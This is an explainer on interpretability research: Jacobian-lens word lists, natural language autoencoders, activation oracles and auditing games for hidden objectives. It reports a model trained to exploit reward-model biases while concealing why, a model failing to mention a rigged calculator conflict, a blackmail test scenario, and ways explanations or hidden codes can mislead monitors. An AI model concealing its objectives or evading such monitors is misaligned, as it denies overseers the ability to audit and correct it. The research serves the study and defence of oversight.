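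An experimental extension called the oracle lens produces short phrases instead of single tokens. The researchers applied it to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, just before the function's return statement. Its phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". The first describes the bug. The second is nearly right, but Python raises a RuntimeError for this mistake. A drawback of the oracle lens is that it requires training two additional models.

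### The part of an activation that words capture

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a long enough sum of these directions could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most *k* token directions, with no negative weights. They usually set *k* at 25 or less. Words capture the part of an activation given by its closest point in J-space and miss the remainder.

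The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by adding token directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of directions added was about 25.

On a scale from 0 for the first layer to 100 for the last, the word lists are meaningful from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier lists are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next token. Between layers 38 and 92, J-space never explains more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

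The 25 active tokens represent far fewer separate ideas. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the single word "shark", the active tokens already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers then gave it lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were active at any one time, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category became active after the first few, including words the model had not yet read, so it was probably representing the category rather than remembering 80 items. Anthropic invited reviews of the study, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In them, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, suggest that J-space may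 hold a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of independent contents.

### What changes when researchers swap the words

To test whether the model uses the words on its list, the researchers replaced some of them with others. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention a spider, but "spider" appears in the middle layers. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

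Swapping the animals, and similar swaps, took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This counts against the possible objection that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", because then both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

In another test, the researchers built representations of the unspoken steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing, such as China, in different ways. They then split each representation into its J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant token directions fixed, the figure for the remainder fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence had passed through directions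 tied to words at a later stage.

Other tasks did not depend on the words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
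| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was on the word lists in every type of task, but the model used it only when it had to name the language or infer something from it. Someone monitoring the model therefore can't assume that a word on the list is driving its behaviour.

The researchers also returned to the character counter that Gurnee had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that Sonnet 4.5 had the count available throughout but put it in the form of words only when the task required it. While the model continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared on the lists, although it broke the lines in about the right places. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and it answered 46. When they swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties,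 it answered 65. The same swap did not change where it broke lines.

### What survives without them

The researchers then removed the ten strongest token directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero, and it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets.

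Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think the model used the written steps for work it would otherwise have done in J-space. If so, a model that writes less of its reasoning may do more of it in J-space, where the lens could still detect some of it.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, notes that removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, can also make the text less coherent. Some of the losses may therefore reflect general damage. But at most positions in ordinary text, removing the directions disturbed the model's next-token predictions much less than it did on the multi-step questions, so general damage probably doesn't explain all of the collapse in multi-step reasoning.

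### Whether the remaining 90% is alien

If words capture at most 10% of the variation in activations, the other 90% may be alien. The evidence supports this in one sense, because most of what the model computes does not take the form of words. When researchers traced how Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they found "21", "42" and "49" in the right order, along with "doubled". Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside J-space. Most of the influence on the answer also passed through parts of the activations that the lens could not translate into words.

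However, a representation can have ordinary content without taking the form of words. The researchers asked the model to talk about familiar concepts and used its activations to make a representation of each one. Typically, only 6–7% of the variation in these representations lay in J-space. Variation is a squared length, so the part in J-space was about a quarter as long as the whole representation (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). Since more than 90% of the variation in an everyday concept's representation typically falls outside J-space, a similar figure for whole activations doesn't show how much of a model is alien. *J-Space* adds that a share of variation is not a share of the model's dimensions and does not translate directly into an amount of information.

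Much of what the researchers identified outside J-space was also mundane. They compared J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder. At most about 15% of the features lined up with a few token directions and weren't simply predicting the next token. The features furthest from J-space included one for the loop variable in code that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. No single word names either feature, but a phrase easily describes each. The character count is another example, because people have already explained it in detail.

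The results on multi-step reasoning support the reply to the argument about misunderstanding, since they show that a tool that takes fairly little compute can reveal steps the model never writes down. But the test questions were about spiders, countries and other things with names, and for the comparisons with older lenses, the researchers chose intermediate steps that could be written as single tokens. They could not have tested an intermediate step unlike any human concept this way, because nobody would have known which word to look for.

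The method had trouble even with some familiar concepts. In another experiment, the researchers swapped concepts in prompts that asked for different facts about them. Swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words failed in all 48. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match the number tokens.

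Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Placing line breaks and writing fluent Spanish don't depend on J-space, and a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might not either.

### A label that was too ordinary

The study also gives an example of a feature that a reader could misunderstand. One sparse autoencoder feature responded most strongly to hoaxes, April Fools' papers and other made-up text, written as technical passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant. Someone who labelled the feature from its strongest examples, as researchers usually do, might have called it "technical exposition". The Jacobian lens instead gave the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

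The researchers checked the new reading with a prompt in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive. The feature was active on this rather contrived scenario. When they suppressed it, the number of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

This supports the premise that a reader may accept a simple but wrong description, and the mistake would have hidden something relevant to safety. But the feature's content, "suspicious or made-up text," is an ordinary human concept, and a second tool was enough to find it.

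### Where the word lists fall short

The most obvious limit is the vocabulary, because a concept needs its own token to appear properly on the list. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A second version of the method addressed this with a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, built from the activations just before the model would say the word. This version worked about equally well for short and long words, while the original became much less reliable as words took up more tokens. But it sometimes showed only the answer and missed the intermediate steps, and someone still had to choose the words in advance.

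A list also lacks grammar, so the reader has to work out how the items are connected and may get it wrong. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct thought about spiders or from a false claim that a spider has lost eight legs.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are unreadable. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged table may be too crude to work across so many layers. An experiment that fed the model blends of two country names, and did not rely on the lens, gives some support to the first explanation. In the early layers, the activations reflected the mixture, but from around layer 38 they settled on one country or the other. This suggests that something changes in the model at that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers lack meaningful content.

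Some lists in the readable layers make no sense either. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these come from noise, from concepts without single-token names, or from "genuine content we are failing to recognize". They have not measured how often such lists occur. That frequency is the most important missing figure for the argument about misunderstanding, because alien representations would be most likely to turn up in these lists.

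### Reviews and tests on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work on language models at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the invited reviews. He considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and he wants more data on false positives. He and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens averaged over only 25 prompts.

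Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. In a new finding from the replication, tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared after ambiguous text, such as a line that could be either prose or verse. When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen became worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. Nanda calls the result preliminary. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that no single token can name. If he is right, a representation that is readable in one model can look wordless in another simply because their vocabularies differ.

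*J-Space* reports a much smaller test on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test used a single prompt, but it shows that the method can find an unspoken step in a small model too.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* is much more critical. It argues that the lens is built to find whatever the model is disposed to report, so its findings are, unsurprisingly, reportable. This is a fair objection to some of the results, but it is weaker against the experiments in which a swap changed the answer to one question without affecting another task about the same passage.

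The essay also describes an early outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged that the change is more gradual in some models and that they set the late boundary partly after seeing the data. So the range from 38 to 92 is best treated as specific to Sonnet 4.5, and an auditor would have to find the readable layers separately for each model.

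The edge of J-space may not be sharp either. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes injecting known concepts into a model both inside and outside J-space. The model named only the concepts inside it, but its ability to report a concept changed gradually as Viswanath widened the space. A natural language autoencoder identified concepts both inside and outside J-space, with no false positives in four control conditions. These results suggest that people can sometimes use a tool to put into words a representation that the model itself cannot report, although the injections were artificial and some information may be impossible to verbalise with any tool.

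## Translating activations into paragraphs

The Jacobian lens produces lists of words, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool used to identify concepts outside J-space in Viswanath's test, writes sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic developed the method and used it in safety audits of its own models. Anyone can read the explanations, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

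### From numbers to text and back

Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions, so researchers can't use one to train a translator. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an alternative in which one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original activation, the better the text is considered to explain it.

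1. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and record its activation at one layer and one token. They scale every activation to length 1.
2. A copy of the model, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to describe the activation. The researchers insert the activation itself into the prompt, where a token's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
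3. A second copy, the activation reconstructor, reads only those passages. It has no layers beyond the one under study, and a learned formula converts its final activation into a guess at the original.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring the guess closer to the original.

In symbols, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

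FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and the NLA reduces this to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it makes no error.

Two unmodified copies of the model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, without the summaries, to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to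 better reconstructions. The reconstructor kept learning from the verbalizer's descriptions during this stage. FVE rose to 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

At an FVE of 0.7, 30% of the variation is missing. Some of it may be content that English can't express well, but we can't tell how much from the score. It may also include exact wording, minor details that the verbalizer left out, and content that the verbalizer described correctly but the reconstructor failed to convert. As with the J-space figures, a small share of the variation may strongly affect what the model does next, or not affect it at all.

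The recovered 70% needs the same caution. If a description mentions only Korean history, the reconstructor can still recover whatever usually accompanies Korean history in the model's activations. It can also score well when the description merely quotes the original text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions.

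### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so training could produce a code that works only between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. In early experiments without the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text even as the FVE rose. Starting from summaries gives the verbalizer a readable style, and reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving far from it. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code, but they have not seen this in their runs.

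To look for a hidden code, the researchers altered the explanations before the reconstructor read them. Reordering the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and these reductions did not grow during training. Rewriting the text to make it coherent, or cutting it to two or three sentences, reduced the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. Translation into French would destroy a code based on word order or exact phrasing, so the tests are good evidence that the meaning of the words carries most of the information.

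A code that gave ordinary words unusual meanings could pass the same tests. Suppose the two models had come to use "politeness" for a kind of deceit. The French version would contain *politesse*, and the reconstructor could still recover the right activation. More generally, Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that if the words in every explanation change their meanings in a consistent way, and the reconstructor undoes the change, every reconstruction score stays the same, even though someone who reads the words in their usual sense will be misled.

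Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on synthetic stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording lost most of its usefulness, while the true claims remained useful. The evidence for such codes is weaker in larger models. For an NLA built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Denamganaï found that an outside reconstructor could use the explanations as well as the original. For an NLA built on Google's Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better than an outside one on some tests, so it may share a few private conventions with the model that writes the explanations.

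### An English prompt and a Russian answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations had described the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

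They then counted references to languages in the explanations of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the eventual language appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for faint clues to a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

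This is strong evidence that an NLA can reveal something nobody specified in advance, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that it is "difficult to imagine what question we could have posed" to reach the same observation with a tool that answers questions. But "this user is really Russian" is a familiar kind of thought, and the surprise was that the model represented it on so little evidence. The case therefore only partly supports the reply to the argument about misunderstanding, because it shows that the tool works on unexpected content but not whether it works on unfamiliar content.

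### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are specific claims that are false or that the activation doesn't support. For a prompt about a man and a carrot, one explanation included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, included the title *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that was not mentioned in the text.

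Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract claims about the input text from the explanations and check them. Claims about themes, such as "Korean dynastic history", were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

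An audit shows how the researchers use these patterns. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence of individual features, also suggested that the model had calculated the answer beforehand. Someone who had seen only the explanation that mentioned deception could easily have drawn a more alarming conclusion.

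In principle, the reconstructor could help identify false claims, since removing one should do little harm to the reconstruction. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones did more damage on average than removing false ones, but the results for individual claims were noisy. Removing false claims related to the text also did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is to be expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. For example, a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still points to roughly the right activations.

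Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction depended noticeably on the original claim in only about 2% of cases. The test was not very sensitive. A related control, which looked for a topic that the activation did contain, detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed real cases at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. A probe was about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in the activation. The verbalizer had learned its style from summaries full of specifics, so it may supply details to match that style.

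Rewarding accuracy helps but has drawbacks. Bazzani and Mossing first penalised false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. For example, one text announced an event held by a university's Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy called it an "academic event or presentation announcement", which was safer but less useful. Rewarding accuracy only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate without making the explanations much vaguer. However, it also made the NLA less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected by steering. This is worrying for anyone looking for unexpected concepts, because the input text gives no clue to an injected concept.

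### Finding the right activation for the wrong reason

An auditor can catch false statements about a text fairly easily by reading it, but false statements about what the model is doing with the text are harder to catch. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two parts: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

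Experiments that act on the model provide a better check. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line referred to a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they made this change strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time.

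In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers more often. They consider this evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that steering could have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain kind of output. They are right to be cautious, because the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

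Two later studies tested whether the explanations help a reader who can't intervene. Denamganaï asked AI monitors to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the false accounts differed from it in one or two details. Gain measures how much of the distance from guessing to a perfect score a monitor covered. If guessing would score 25%, a gain of 12% means a score of 25 + 0.12 × 75 = 34%. A language model that read the NLA explanations gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while one that read the conversation itself gained 92–100%. Monitors did much better at picking out which conversation an explanation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen, so the explanations identified the subject but rarely gave enough detail to tell the true account from the false ones.

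Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function in a script because of the function's parameter names. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. Both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour usually appeared in the NLA output, but the output explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

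### The nearest familiar description

Most of these failures involve ordinary content. An activation that contains something unlike any human concept could be even harder to describe correctly, because the verbalizer learned to write from human-style summaries written by Claude. The prompt asked Claude to list the features a language model would find most useful for predicting the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. A verbalizer trained this way may give an unfamiliar representation the closest description that Claude would have written.

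Reinforcement learning discourages this, but perhaps only weakly. In the earlier example of a model with its own category for a polite lie told to get out of a conversation, "politeness" alone captured 36% of the category's squared length and "polite deceit in a hurry" captured 77%. The longer description would therefore get a higher reward, but if the category makes up only 1% of the variation in the activations, the FVE rises by just 0.41 percentage points. The verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens, and describing other content may increase the reward more per word. If the category is also rare, training gives even less incentive to describe it well.

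Bazzani and Mossing found signs that useful content can lose this competition. They scored explanations on whether they included a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had to answer immediately, and whether they indicated when a book was written. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They suspect that the verbalizer replaced this information with material more useful for reconstruction but less useful for auditing. This is close to the third premise of the argument about misunderstanding, that a tool omits content that takes too many words to describe.

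Much of the explanations' plausibility also seems to come from how training starts. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which other researchers began with an NLA that made implausible claims. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. If an implausible explanation can score nearly as well as a plausible one, an explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it describes a strange representation correctly.

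None of these experiments shows an NLA describing an unfamiliar representation as a familiar one. To test for that directly, researchers would have to plant a representation whose meaning they knew but could not name in a word or two, then read the verbalizer's description of it. The steering tests come closest, but they used only concepts with ordinary names.

### What may not go into words

Some information may have no adequate description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this worry speculative and illustrate it with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The verbalizer is a modified copy of the same model, so it may have the same limitation. The researchers are unsure whether an NLA would find such safety-relevant information,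 but report that the problem "does not appear to have been a barrier" in their audits so far.

Their experience is some evidence that the tool works, since the audits produced findings that other methods confirmed, but it doesn't show how often the tool missed something. An NLA that leaves out an important representation still produces several fluent paragraphs, so an auditor would notice the omission only if another method had found the missing content.

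NLAs can at least reveal more than a model can report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. In other tests, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing fact without admitting it. The NLA explanations sometimes pointed to the fabrication with phrases such as "mock license records", and transcripts without a fabrication produced false alarms about 1% of the time. Information that a model fails to report may therefore still be possible to put into words, although the information in these tests was again familiar.

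The clearest example of an omission comes from Denamganaï, who put hints in multiple-choice questions and reran each question without its hint to check whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had mattered, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on a different model. Their scores stopped improving early in training, and they suggest that the activations may contain little information of this sort. The probe result makes that explanation less convincing for the two models Denamganaï studied. But "the hint changed the answer" is easy to say in English, so the omission doesn't show that the information was unverbalisable. The verbalizer may have received too little reward for including it.

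### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this on a mixture of tasks with known answers. In one demonstration, a model was playing Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the word from the model's activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also studied models playing Taboo. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo-playing version and gave the difference to an NLA. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

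Questions make it easier to get a relevant answer, but they can also suggest one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. For instance, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" is neutral, while "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests an explanation. One oracle also produced a confident but made-up account about memorable brand names for a prompt about bypassing electronic locks. These oracles had a simple training recipe, so better ones may be less sensitive to wording.

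An oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the nearby text. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test designed to prevent this. Qwen 3 32B received mathematics problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The researchers picked 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could follow either version. The words were the same for both versions, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle classified both versions the same way for 53 of the 54 fragments, and it never correctly identified what was missing. In a separate test, about half of its answers were vague or generic.

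*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends using better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the work of interpreting an activation between two models. One reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and the other answers questions from that reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, people can check whether the error was already in the reconstruction. On clinical summaries, this method invented patients' names far less often than oracles that answer directly. But it is designed to reconstruct the source text, so it would be a poor way to find something the model represents that isn't in that text.

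The main drawback of using an oracle on unfamiliar representations is that someone has to think of a question, though a broad one may sometimes be enough. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the researchers steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate. A language model that read the resulting text noticed nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change from the activations. The researchers' questions to the oracle included "Is the model behaving strangely?", which someone could ask without having a name for the change.

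## A hidden objective that one tool missed and another named

An auditor may suspect that something is wrong with a model without knowing what to ask. Such audits are also hard to score, because nobody knows for certain what a real model's objectives are. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got around the scoring problem by training a model to have a hidden objective that they had chosen.

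### A model with a known secret

The hidden objective concerns reward models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that developers train chatbots partly by having a second AI system, the reward model, score their answers. The reward model learns to imitate human judgement, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One is that reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku first learned about the biases from made-up documents about a non-existent University of Oxford paper. The researchers then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. They left the other five out of this stage, but the model acted on those too.

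Those five biases let the researchers be confident about the model's motive. Adding chocolate to an omelette and giving a country's population in brackets have nothing in common, except that the documents say reward models rate both highly. Memorising 47 separate habits would not explain why the model picked up five more. An auditor's report can therefore be checked against a right answer, which is that the model does whatever it believes reward models will score highly.

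### The contest between human teams

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. After investigating freely, each team was told about one of the model's odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, two teams could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a third had the training data but no SAEs, and the fourth had only the access that a paying customer would have. All but the fourth team succeeded.

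One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. The team without SAEs wrote the start of the model's answer to look like private notes about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Once a team found the documents, it could read the full list of biases in them.

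SAEs were not necessary, since one team won without them. Both teams with SAEs also had the training data, so we can't tell from the contest whether SAEs would have been enough without that data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

The researchers also wondered whether the winning SAE feature had revealed something the model was hiding. They entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the crucial documents equally well. The sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so the team could have found the documents without looking inside the model.

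The SAE did better on a harder test. When the query was the chocolate omelette recipe, the search returned other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

### A dictionary without the right entry

People can't play this game twice, because they remember the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which can start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

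Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that did not include the invented documents. This is because an SAE's dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training fills them with the features that most reduce the average error. A feature that halves the error wherever it is active, but is active in only one text in a million, would lower the average error by about 0.00005%. A feature for a concept that never appears in the training text would not lower it at all.

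If the model then uses the missing concept during an audit, the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or gets spread over features with other meanings. The list of features doesn't show that anything is missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with an SAE trained on generic text. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. An auditor could have understood every label correctly and still ended up with only a list of unrelated quirks.

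The gap was smaller in an open copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and examined the result with an SAE that was not trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents, so it was a signal of the behaviours' common cause.

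In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, along with some text about machine learning. Someone working from ordinary examples might well have labelled it "technical content". The researchers found the feature among the 20 most active, but they already knew the hidden objective, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

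Tools that output single words have a similar weakness. *Diff Mining* (Kocher et al., 2026) compared the scores that the Llama copy and the original model gave to possible next tokens, and collected the tokens that the copy favoured more. These included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", which the researchers take to be the theme that connects the biases. This is a useful clue, but a reader would still have to work out that the theme was reward models and that the model was trying to please them.

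### AI auditors with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an NLA. They trained the NLA, like the SAE, only on generic text. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original contest. It could always talk to the model, and they varied its other tools.

To win, a report had to show that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, identifying training documents that described the biases, or using the model's internal states to show that the model classed its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rule until Opus's grades matched theirs.

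The earlier study's rule had given too little credit to evidence from internal states, so the researchers added a clause about such evidence. This was reasonable, because an auditor without the training data can't succeed by finding training documents. But the auditor and its software had also changed, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier 13%.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
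|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Success rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |

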